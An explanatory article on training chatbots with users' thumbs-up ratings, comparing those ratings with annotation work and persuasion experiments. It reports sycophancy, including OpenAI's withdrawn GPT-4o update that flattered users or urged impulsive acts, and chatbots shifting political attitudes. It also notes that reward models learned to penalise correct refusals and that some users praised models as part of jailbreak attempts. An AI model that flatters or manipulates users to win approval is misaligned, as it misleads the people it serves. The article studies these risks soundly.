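# Thumbs-up ratings from chatbot users as a training signal, and their likeness to persuasion experiments

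## How a user's thumbs-up becomes part of a chatbot's training

User ratings are the thumbs-up, thumbs-down and similar reactions that people give a chatbot's replies during ordinary use. The companies that run chatbots can use these ratings in training to make replies of the kind people liked more likely and those they disliked rarer. An older source of judgments is annotators, whom companies recruit, usually for pay, to judge replies under written instructions. A user has no such instructions, and she is rating a conversation she took part in, so the reply may already have changed what she thinks. In that respect she resembles a participant in a persuasion experiment, a randomised study that measures how far a message or conversation changes people's stated attitudes.

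Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tells users that when they press either thumb, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train models on the feedback after removing the link to the user's identity. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out of training can still rate ChatGPT's replies.

### The stages of training

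A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing. At this point it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a pre-trained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of office and stopped.

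In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good replies in example conversations. In the stage after that, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own replies, a scoring system grades them, and a training algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote sample answers for a fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked alternative outputs for a set of 33,000. The team trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it to score the language model's answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs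 of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

A reward model is trained to predict human judgments. It takes in a conversation and a reply and outputs a single number. Developers need one because reinforcement learning requires a score for every trial reply, and asking a person each time would cost far too much. The number serves as a reward signal, which is any score that training uses to make some replies more likely and others less. A model trained on the score alone can drift into bad or ungrammatical text, so developers subtract a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned model.

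A program can check some answers, such as those to mathematics problems, without a human judge. Lambert describes a separate, newer branch of reinforcement learning built on such checks. RLHF covers the rest, chiefly tone, style and preferences that nobody can write down as a rule.

### Choosing between two replies, or marking one

Annotators usually work by comparison. An annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength *p*, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)). Writing each strength as *e* raised to a score *r* gives the usual form:

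P(A beats B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the reply the annotator chose.

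Lambert points out that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the prediction. Because the two replies share a topic, a conversation and a reader, an annotator's good mood or liking for the subject mostly cancels out. But the preferred reply may still be poor, since the annotator picks one even when both are wrong.

A thumbs-up usually has no rival reply beside it, so the natural quantity to model is P(thumbs-up | conversation, reply), the probability that a user gives this reply a thumbs-up in this conversation. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this kind alongside one that compares replies, for Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their thumbs-up model is a yes-or-no classifier whose loss is −log P when the user gave a thumbs-up and −log(1 − P) otherwise. Users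 who read the reply and moved on count as not giving a thumbs-up, so the classifier learns both what people like and when they bother to press a button.

A thumbs-up rates a single reply, so there is no second reply from the same conversation to compare it with, and the conversation's own effect on the rating doesn't cancel out. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied a good deal between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict ratings well from the type of conversation, with little regard to the quality of the reply. It also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had sounded in earlier turns.

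Developers can also skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the marks themselves. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method for this, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The name honours the two psychologists behind prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more than gains. For each reply the method computes *r*, the logarithm of how much more probable the reply has become since training began. In the form given in *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, the loss is:

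- for a reply marked desirable, λ(D) × (1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*)))
- for a reply marked undesirable, λ(U) × σ(β(*r* − *z*))

Here *z* is the reference point, roughly how far the model has already moved on average, and β sets how quickly the effect levels off. Training pushes *r* above *z* for liked replies and below it for disliked ones. The two λ weights let developers compensate when one kind of rating greatly outnumbers the other.

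Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the method matched or beat direct preference optimisation, a standard way of training on pairs, in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. The method still performed well with as many as 90% of the desirable examples removed. Much of this evidence comes from comparison data that the researchers split into single marked replies. It shows that marks on single replies can train a model well, but not whether marks from a live product are good ones.

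### Adding reward signals together

A commercial chatbot answers to several reward signals at once. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company lists some of the questions behind its own: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Developers give each signal a weight, and in the simplest scheme the total reward is a weighted sum:

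total = *w*₁ × *r*₁ + *w*₂ × *r*₂ + …

Suppose a user describes her plan to put her savings into a friend's restaurant and asks for the chatbot's opinion. Reply A points out that her figures leave out the rent. Reply B praises her courage and mentions costs in passing. Reply A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for approval, which measures how favourably the user judges the reply. Reply B scores 0.5 for correctness and 0.8 for approval. Let correctness have weight 1 and approval weight *w*.

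| Weight on approval | Total for A | Total for B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | A |
| 2/3 | 1.03 | 1.03 | tie |
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 1.14 | B |

B wins once *w* exceeds 2/3, which is A's lead in correctness (0.4) divided by B's lead in approval (0.6). The threshold depends on the replies being compared. If their correctness scores were nearly equal, at 0.72 for A and 0.70 for B, it would drop to about 0.03, and almost any weight on approval would make B win. Scores this close are likely in opinion-laden conversations about politics, values, relationships or one's own conduct, where the user can't easily check the answer and an automatic scorer may not be able to either. A weight on approval that looks modest across all of a chatbot's traffic can therefore outweigh correctness in these conversations.

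Training shifts the model from A towards B by an amount that depends on B's lead in reward, rather than switching it completely at the threshold. Ethayarajh and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result of training under a penalty of strength β. Each reply's starting probability is multiplied by *e* raised to its reward divided by β, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. When *w* is 0.8, B's reward is 0.08 higher than A's. A model that began by writing A and B equally often would then end up writing B about 2.2 times as often as A if β is 0.1, and about 55 times as often if β is 0.02. The weaker the penalty developers choose, the more a small lead in reward changes what the model writes.

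Real systems vary this scheme. Nie and colleagues describe a composite in which annotators' preferences are the main component and predicted user behaviour is a secondary one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta model on heart reactions. They gave each reward model its own set of prompts and weighted the resulting tasks.

### From BlenderBot 3 to the large assistants

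Web search engines learned from their users' behaviour well before chatbots did. In 2019 Hancock and colleagues described a "self-feeding chatbot", which inferred from people's written responses whether they liked its last message. Another early system, in the text-based fantasy game LIGHT, learned by imitating what players wrote in the dialogue.

In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a model with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States and put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on its messages. A thumbs-down brought up a menu of reasons, such as "off topic". In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that data from paid crowdworkers "does not ultimately scale in size" and may not reflect what real users care about. In the early data, users liked 4% of the large model's messages and disliked about 3%. Crowdworkers who reviewed a sample from a smaller version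 agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. The gap between those figures means little, because three crowdworkers judged each message and it counted as disliked if any one of them disliked it, which made it easier to agree with a dislike than with a like.

The successor, BlenderBot 3x, learned from these visitors' conversations and feedback. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, describe a release of more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. In the part they analysed, 31% of users had given at least one rating. Crowdworkers judged 90% of the liked messages good, only somewhat more than the 82.5% for messages with no rating. They also judged 53% of the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical to be good. Around 30% of participants had held adversarial or abusive conversations, some of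 them trying to trick the model into bad behaviour.

Xu and colleagues therefore built their reward model from crowdworkers' annotations as well as user feedback. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new model's responses good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, but it is unknown how much of the gain came from the thumbs ratings.

The large assistants had far more traffic. Nie and colleagues released eight successive versions of Meta's character models to the public. They used the thumbs-up model only to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning data, not directly in reinforcement learning. OpenAI used thumbs ratings more directly, including a reward signal based on them in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

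Ratings are attractive because they cost almost nothing to collect once the buttons exist. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for annotators' comparisons, by contrast, costs around $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks, and warns that teams may have to discard much of the early work. Few replies attract a rating, but the total can still be large. At BlenderBot 3's rate, a million replies would bring in 40,000 likes, more than the number of prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

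A better argument for user ratings than their cost is that they come from the people the product serves. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves. Han and colleagues object to this because expert annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and everyday users may want something else. Anyone who objects to user ratings has to consider that the alternative lets a few dozen contractors and their employer decide what a good answer is.

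### Approval, attitude change and sycophancy

A thumbs-up expresses approval, which may or may not come with a change of belief. Attitude change is the difference that a message or conversation makes to how strongly a person says they agree with a claim. Researchers can estimate it by asking people to rate their agreement, say from 0 to 100, and comparing those who had the conversation with a randomly chosen group who did not. A reply is sycophantic if it agrees with or affirms a user when the facts or the situation call for correction or doubt. Lambert's definition focuses on stated beliefs and flattery at the expense of truth. OpenAI's account of its own failure is broader and includes replies that fuelled a user's anger or urged them towards impulsive acts.

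The woman with the restaurant plan could give a thumbs-up for different reasons. She may have arrived certain, been flattered by reply B, and left just as certain. She may have arrived undecided and decided to invest because of B's warmth, so that her approval rests partly on a belief the reply produced. Or she may have received reply A, seen that the rent made the plan unworkable, and been grateful. The training data would contain the same thumbs-up in all three cases.

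Lambert records an open question, which he credits to a remark by the researcher John Schulman: given the risk of sycophancy, should the person who writes a prompt also judge the replies? A company that employs annotators can assign the two jobs to different people, but a user who rates a reply also wrote the prompt, and she rates the reply after it has affected her. It is therefore unclear whether her rating assesses the reply, as an annotator's does, or measures the reply's effect on her.

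## User ratings compared with annotation work and persuasion experiments

If a rating mainly measures what a reply did to the user, then a company that trains on ratings may be teaching its chatbot to influence people. The argument for this conclusion has six premises, and the last should follow from the other five:

1. The people who rate replies have no training, no instructions and no incentive to be accurate.
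2. They judge a conversation they took part in.
3. That conversation is often opinion-laden.
4. Under such conditions, chatbots change people's attitudes.
5. People give higher ratings to replies that sway or affirm them.
6. So training on ratings rewards influence over the user.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the conditions under which people rate replies. They don't establish the conclusion on their own, because someone with no training who has just discussed her marriage with a chatbot may still judge its advice fairly. They matter because they determine which evidence applies. If rating a reply is like annotation, the relevant research is on how accurate judges are and how well they agree. If it is like taking part in a persuasion experiment, research on attitude change is more relevant.

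### An annotation project and a persuasion experiment

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines used to collect more than 40,000 comparisons for NVIDIA. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to work on science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code.

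Each annotator read a prompt that someone else had typed to a chatbot, along with two replies from different models. Unless the task had to be skipped under the guidelines, the annotator scored each reply from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and helpfulness, and wrote 50 to 250 words to justify each helpfulness score. The annotator then chose the better reply on a six-step scale and gave a brief reason. Annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use AI tools. The form also had a box to tick if the reply "should have addressed a false premise, mistake, or ambiguity in the prompt". This comes close to a test for sycophancy, which users who have just enjoyed being flattered have little reason to apply.

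Three to five annotators judged each pair of replies independently. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. For example, if five annotators scored a pair −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first reply, the researchers would keep −2, −2 and −1 and record the pair as −2, a clear win for the first reply. They discarded a pair if the three closest scores spanned more than 2 points, as −3, 1 and 3 do. They took a gap that large as a sign that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important.

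The remaining judgments agreed closely, at 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is partly due to removing outlying judgments and disputed pairs. *HelpSteer2* (2024), on an earlier dataset in the same series, better shows the effort needed to reach agreement. Agreement was low at first, but reached 0.706 for helpfulness after the researchers clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases and the contractor put every annotation through at least two human reviews.

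Persuasion experiments follow a different procedure. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three large experiments with a typical design. The 76,977 participants were adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant took a short writing test and was then randomly assigned a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about the issue from 0 to 100 and explained their views in writing.

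She then talked with a chatbot for two to ten turns. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade her of a particular position, using one of eight approaches such as storytelling or presenting facts. Afterwards she rated the same statements again, explained any change, answered questions about the conversation and was debriefed. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The table sets these two designs beside the ratings that users leave on chatbots.

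| | Annotation project | Persuasion experiment | User ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Recruited annotators, with specialists for science, code and languages | Paid volunteers from a study website | Any user who chooses to press a button |
| Instructions | Detailed guidelines with definitions and examples | Questions about agreement with set statements | Two icons, sometimes with a menu of reasons |
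| Pay | Yes, at rates the contractors set | Fixed fee | None |
| Quality checks | Three to five judges per pair; researchers remove outliers | Writing test before entry | None at the time of rating; developers may filter later |
| Choice of topic | Researchers sample prompts from chat logs | Researchers assign an issue at random | The user decides |
| Number of turns | 3.5 turns of context on average; only the last reply counts | 2 to 10, with an average of 7 | No set number |
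| Personal stake | Little, since the prompt is a stranger's | Varies with the issue | Often high, since the problem may be the user's own |
| Means of checking | Web search | No checking step in the design | Whatever the user looks up unprompted |
| Data collected | Scores, a preference and written reasons | Agreement before and after, reasons, views of the conversation | Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or nothing |
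| Control group | No | Yes | No |

Annotators and participants in persuasion experiments also answer different kinds of questions. An annotator answers a question about the reply and can get it wrong, while a participant in a persuasion experiment reports her own attitude, which has no correct answer to check it against. A thumb icon doesn't specify which kind of question the user is answering.

### Untrained users as judges

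Premise 1 is nearly right as a description. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) examined ChatGPT's feedback buttons as they were in May 2023. Pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down opened a text box with a few checkboxes, based on the idea that replies should be helpful, honest and harmless. A year later, users who pressed thumbs-down got a menu of categories instead. Both versions were much less detailed than guidelines that define five levels of correctness.

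The claim about incentives is too strong, though. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, of whom 152 had left written comments through the interface. Their most common main motive was to contribute to AI development, and concern about social or ethical problems was the least common of the listed motives. Nobody paid these users to be careful, but many wanted their feedback to be useful.

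Training doesn't make annotators neutral either, because their judgments partly reflect what their employers taught them to value. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors for InstructGPT partly by how well they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, a category that included political material. Wang and colleagues noticed that Scale AI's annotators tended to give firm verdicts, while Translated's more often called one reply only slightly better. They suspect that the two companies had trained their staff differently, though easier prompts in the multilingual part of the data could also explain the difference.

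If untrained people's errors are random, a company can overcome them by collecting more ratings. For example, if each user has a 70% chance of recognising the better of two replies, a majority of 101 users will almost certainly be right. But if some shared inclination lowers each user's chance to 40%, adding users makes the majority less likely to be right. It is right about 25% of the time with 11 users and only about 2% of the time with 101.

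Public chat logs let researchers study the messages people write after a chatbot's reply. Like thumbs ratings, these messages come from untrained users reacting to their own conversations. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. About 82% of the messages expressed no clear view of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers also read 200 of the messages themselves and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the last reply, while the rest were questions that followed from it.

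Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found a much higher rate of feedback. They labelled 109 conversations by hand from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare anonymous models. More than half of the users' messages in later turns contained feedback. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request or a question about missing details as negative feedback. Automatic classification adds more uncertainty, because the language model they used for it missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback they had found by hand.

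Both teams found that written praise is rare, but BlenderBot 3 users pressed thumbs-up slightly more often than thumbs-down. Satisfied users usually move on to their next request and have a reason to write about the last reply only if something was wrong with it. A button makes approval easy enough to express. Follow-up messages are therefore better for finding where replies fail, while thumbs-ups may record pleasure that would otherwise not appear in the logs.

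Peng and colleagues then trained reward models on this material. They set aside the messages that remained ambiguous and sorted the rest into four levels of satisfaction, which gave them 186,000 examples. Their larger model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hard portion of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better reply when style and length favor the worse one. The best conventional reward model they compared it with scored 62.8%. But on a test of agreement with people's stated preferences, their model scored 62.5% and the best conventional model scored 64.6%.

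Feedback from untrained users thus produced a model that was good at recognising correct answers and slightly worse at predicting which answers people like. This counts against the view that amateur feedback only teaches models to please people. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI also combined ChatGPT users' reports of false statements with other labelled data to train reward models, which made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5.

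But the same project also found a harmful bias that users shared. Users often object when a chatbot correctly declines a dangerous or improper request. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such complaints, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. When they trained their smaller model without the corrections, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on prompts that called for a refusal and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts. The reward model had come to favour compliance almost regardless of the request, because the few hundred mislabelled examples all penalised correct refusals.

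Praise can be skewed in a similar way. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than a random selection. They also read examples and saw users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In some cases, the praise was part of an attempt to get the model to break its safety rules. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies in these logs and were about as common before complaints as before praise, so they can't explain most negative feedback. But Peng and colleagues' experiment shows that rare cases can still have a large effect on training.

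Liu and colleagues also tested whether such feedback improves a chatbot. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, using KTO to encourage replies that had drawn praise and discourage those that had drawn complaints. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, Vicuna scored 6.09 both before and after training on the LMSYS feedback, and 6.15 after training on WildChat's. On WildBench, which has longer and harder tasks from real users, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat's. Mistral did better, especially with the WildChat feedback.

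In a second approach, Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite each unsatisfactory reply in light of the user's objection, and then trained Vicuna on the rewrites. Vicuna did better on MT-Bench, but worse on WildBench, than when it was trained on GPT-4o-mini's direct answers to the original prompts. The researchers suspect that training on users' unspoken wishes makes a model less attentive to detailed instructions.

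Peng and colleagues had more encouraging results when they used their reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score across six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. They had filtered the feedback more heavily and let the reward model score fresh replies during training, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Together they suggest that feedback from untrained users is useful after careful cleaning. But cleaning requires someone to tell justified complaints from unjustified ones, which is feasible for refusals and mathematics but much harder for advice about a divorce.

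### Rating one's own conversation

Premise 2 is true of users by definition, but it is less clear how sharply it separates them from annotators. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, reproduces an interface from Anthropic's early work in which the annotator converses with the model and then picks one of two answers. Lambert adds that it is hard to separate the writer of a prompt from its judge in long exchanges, because the conversation has to continue in real time.

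Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using old conversations. They kept the users' messages from the logs, replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with newly generated ones, and had annotators judge only the last reply. The resulting exchanges had never taken place, but Wang and colleagues checked about a hundred of them before annotation began and found few that seemed unnatural.

Even an annotator who holds the conversation herself differs from an ordinary user. She sees two replies side by side, which reminds her that the chatbot could have answered differently. She is also talking to the chatbot for work, so if it encourages her to invest her savings in a restaurant, she has no real plan to act on and won't lose any money. A user who does have such a plan sees one reply and has to decide what to do. In this respect she is more like Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, who also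 report their views straight after their own conversations.

Unlike an outsider, the user knows what she meant by her prompt. The annotators for *HelpSteer2* needed extra guidance on how to judge helpfulness when a prompt was unclear. If a user asked for a shorter letter and got a longer one, her thumbs-down is better evidence than a stranger's guess. But she has also been exposed to the chatbot's case, including everything it said in earlier turns, which an outsider has not. By the time she rates the reply, the chatbot may have supplied the facts and standards she uses to judge it.

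Which of these matters more depends on whether the user can check the reply against something outside the conversation. A programmer can run the code, so premise 2 mostly means that she is well placed to judge the reply. Premise 2 is a strong point when a person asks whether she was unfair to her sister, because she has only her own account of the quarrel and the chatbot's response.

Users could correct some of these judgments as they learn more, but the interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied did not let them change a rating after submitting it. The woman with the restaurant plan might discover six months later that the rent was too high, and her thumbs-up would still stand. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, contacted some of their participants again after a month to see how much of the attitude change had lasted.

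### How much chatbot use is opinion-laden

Premise 3 depends on what people use chatbots for. The largest study of this, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers the period from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. It used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations without having people read them. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%.

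Most of these messages are not about politics, values or personal conduct. The study classed 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection, and 4.2% as computer programming. Practical guidance made up about 28%, but that category includes tutoring, how-to advice and fitness plans. Writing made up a similar share, and more than half of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text the user supplied.

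None of these categories matches opinion-laden conversation exactly. A question about immigration policy may count as seeking information. A request for help with a letter to an estranged father counts as writing, but the reply may well shape the user's view of the quarrel. The 1.9% figure is therefore better treated as a minimum than as an estimate of all opinion-laden use, which could be several times larger and still be a minority of messages.

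Classifying messages by what the user is trying to do gives another partial view. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* divides messages into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%). OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a page the company updated in October 2026, defines asking as seeking information or clarification, doing as having ChatGPT produce something or perform a task, and expressing as sharing views or feelings without wanting information or a task done. "Should I forgive him?" would count as asking, as would a question about the boiling point of water.

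OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in the second quarter of 2026, while work with images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. People were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside it, where asking remained the largest category. These figures understate technical use because they leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, but that omission matters less for ratings from the ordinary chatbot.

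Premise 3 is therefore false if "often" means in most conversations. But the argument only requires that opinion-laden conversations be numerous, because a chatbot's behaviour when people ask about their marriages or their politics depends heavily on which replies training rewarded in similar conversations, however many translation requests it also handles. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so a few per cent of its traffic is a very large number of conversations.

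Such conversations may also make up a different share of ratings than of messages. Suppose 2% of messages are opinion-laden and users rate the replies to them ten times as often as other replies, because they care more about the subject. Those replies would then supply about 17% of all ratings. If users are instead reluctant to press buttons during a painful conversation, the share would be below 2%. There is no way to tell without a breakdown of ratings by topic.

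Chatterji and colleagues, quoted in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, report that asking messages got higher marks than others, both from an automatic measure of satisfaction and in users' direct feedback. ChatGPT may be better at answering questions than at completing tasks. Or people may notice faults more readily in a finished product, such as a spreadsheet formula that returns an error, than in advice whose quality only becomes apparent later.

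Wang and colleagues told their annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and gave "Which stock should I invest in?" as an example. They also excluded prompts that might call for unsafe content, and discarded pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Their annotators would have skipped the question about the restaurant plan. If the woman had asked about her marriage instead, the researchers might have discarded the pair because of such disagreement.

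These rules are sensible for a dataset meant to provide reliable comparisons, but they make the data least useful on the questions where users are most open to influence. If a developer combines such annotations with user ratings, the annotators can balance the ratings on physics homework but not on whether to put one's savings into a friend's business. In those conversations, the ratings might be the only direct human judgment in the combined data. Other projects have different rules, so a developer could choose to fill this gap.

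### Who presses the button

Chatbot users choose whether to rate a message, and they seldom do. BlenderBot 3's visitors reacted to about 7% of its messages, and roughly 0.1% of replies received the heart reactions that Han and colleagues used. Missing responses are less common in annotation projects and persuasion experiments. An annotator judges every pair she receives unless a rule requires her to skip it, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments fewer than 4% of participants dropped out between assignment and the final questions.

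The people who rate are probably not typical users. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs buttons, although the association was weak. Of the 78 respondents who reported giving no feedback through the interface, about 35% did not know they could. Of the 400 who had used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. The researchers recruited partly from AI forums and screened other candidates by whether they had given feedback, so the survey can't show how common these habits are among all users.

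It does suggest that some people rate repeatedly. A person who rates 100 conversations a year has as much weight in the data as 100 people who rate one each. Peng and colleagues built pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other, and found that the reward models trained on more users consistently did better.

Selection by reply is a more serious problem than selection by person. Suppose a chatbot can answer questions about quarrels at work in two ways, and 100,000 users see each kind of reply. The first kind passionately defends the user. It delights 20% of users, and 1% of those press thumbs-up. The second kind suggests what to say to the colleague. It helps 80% of users, but most of those just close the window, and only 0.05% press thumbs-up.

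| | Stirring defence | Plain suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Users it delights or helps | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Share of those who press thumbs-up | 1% | 0.05% |
| Thumbs-ups | 200 | 40 |

In this invented example, the stirring defence earns five times as many thumbs-ups, although the plain suggestion serves four times as many people. For any reply, the chance of a thumbs-up is the chance that the reply pleases or helps the user, multiplied by the chance that a pleased or helped user clicks. A reward model that predicts thumbs-ups learns this product. The plain suggestion would earn more thumbs-ups than the defence only if more than 0.25% of the people it helped clicked.

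Counting thumbs-downs may not solve the problem. Suppose that 0.1% of the dissatisfied users in each group press thumbs-down. The stirring defence then gets 80 thumbs-downs and the plain suggestion gets 20. This makes 71% of the stirring defence's ratings positive, compared with 67% of the plain suggestion's, so the less useful reply still looks better.

Nobody in this example has changed her mind. The users who loved the stirring defence may have been convinced from the start that their colleague was at fault. Self-selection can therefore reward replies that arouse strong feelings even if premise 4 is false and the chatbot changes nobody's attitudes. It can also penalise pressure, if people who feel that a chatbot is pushing them are especially quick to press thumbs-down. The direction of the effect depends on which emotions make people click, so it cannot be determined from the number of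 clicks alone.

### Topics, intentions and prior beliefs

Users also choose their own topics, unlike participants in the experiments. For part of their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues on which public support was moderate, so that attitudes could move in either direction. A participant might spend nine minutes on a transport policy she had never thought about. Users bring up matters that already concern them. Some have firm opinions and will be harder to persuade than a participant with no interest in transport, while others come because they are undecided and want advice. Results for assigned issues could therefore overstate or understate how persuasive chatbots are in ordinary use.

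The chatbot's instructions also differ. In the experiments, it argues for a position that the researchers chose in advance, whatever the participant thinks. A commercial chatbot ordinarily has no assigned position. It may still influence a user through the considerations it raises and how confidently it answers, but if it is learning from her approval, it is often easiest for it to push her further towards the view she already favours. An experiment that measures movement towards an assigned position can miss this. A woman who goes from 70% to 90% sure that she should leave her job after a sympathetic conversation has changed her attitude, even though nobody set out to persuade her.

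Detecting that change requires knowing what she thought beforehand. Persuasion experiments measure agreement before and after, in both a treatment group and a control group, and a thumbs-up provides none of these four measurements. If average agreement rises from 50 to 60 out of 100 in the treatment group and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the effect is 8 points, because 2 points of the rise would have happened anyway.

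Because Hackenburg and colleagues had measured attitudes before and after each conversation, they could train a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change, then use it to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies. A model trained on thumbs-ups has the same structure but predicts the user's approval instead. Whether it selects similar replies depends on how closely approval and belief change are related, which the ratings do not measure.

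## What persuasion experiments with chatbots have found

Premise 4 is that chatbots change people's attitudes under conditions like those in which users rate replies. Experiments can easily show whether chatbots can change attitudes, but not as easily whether they do so in ordinary use, because in most of these experiments the researchers told the chatbot to persuade.

### How far attitudes move

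Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test, with 19 models and 707 British political issues, from high-speed rail to police facial recognition. Most of their control group also talked with a chatbot, but about nonpolitical subjects such as dogs or phones, so the comparison leaves out any effect of merely chatting with a machine.

Across all the conditions tested, a persuasive conversation moved people's agreement an average of 9.4 points out of 100 towards the assigned position. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the average was 15.2 points. Conversations with the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters, moved agreement by 1.2 points, which could have been chance. Those with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved it by 11.8. These averages don't show how the change was distributed. A 9-point effect could mean that everyone moved 9 points, or that a third of people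 moved 27 and the rest didn't move.

The 76,977 participants came from 42,357 Prolific accounts, so many people took part more than once. After each study, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them. People who returned may have been more wary, which would make the measured effects too small.

Some participants read a single 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. The message moved them by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved people 2.9 points further. A month later the researchers asked the same questions again:

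| | Immediately | After a month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT-4o conversation | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Second GPT-4o conversation | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| Written message | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

More than a third of the effect lasted, which is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But the advantage of conversation over a written message had almost disappeared, so much of what conversation added seems to have been short-lived. Users press thumbs-up while that part of the effect is strongest.

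Chatbots have had smaller effects where people's opinions are probably firmer. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarises an experiment on the 2024 American presidential election with more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

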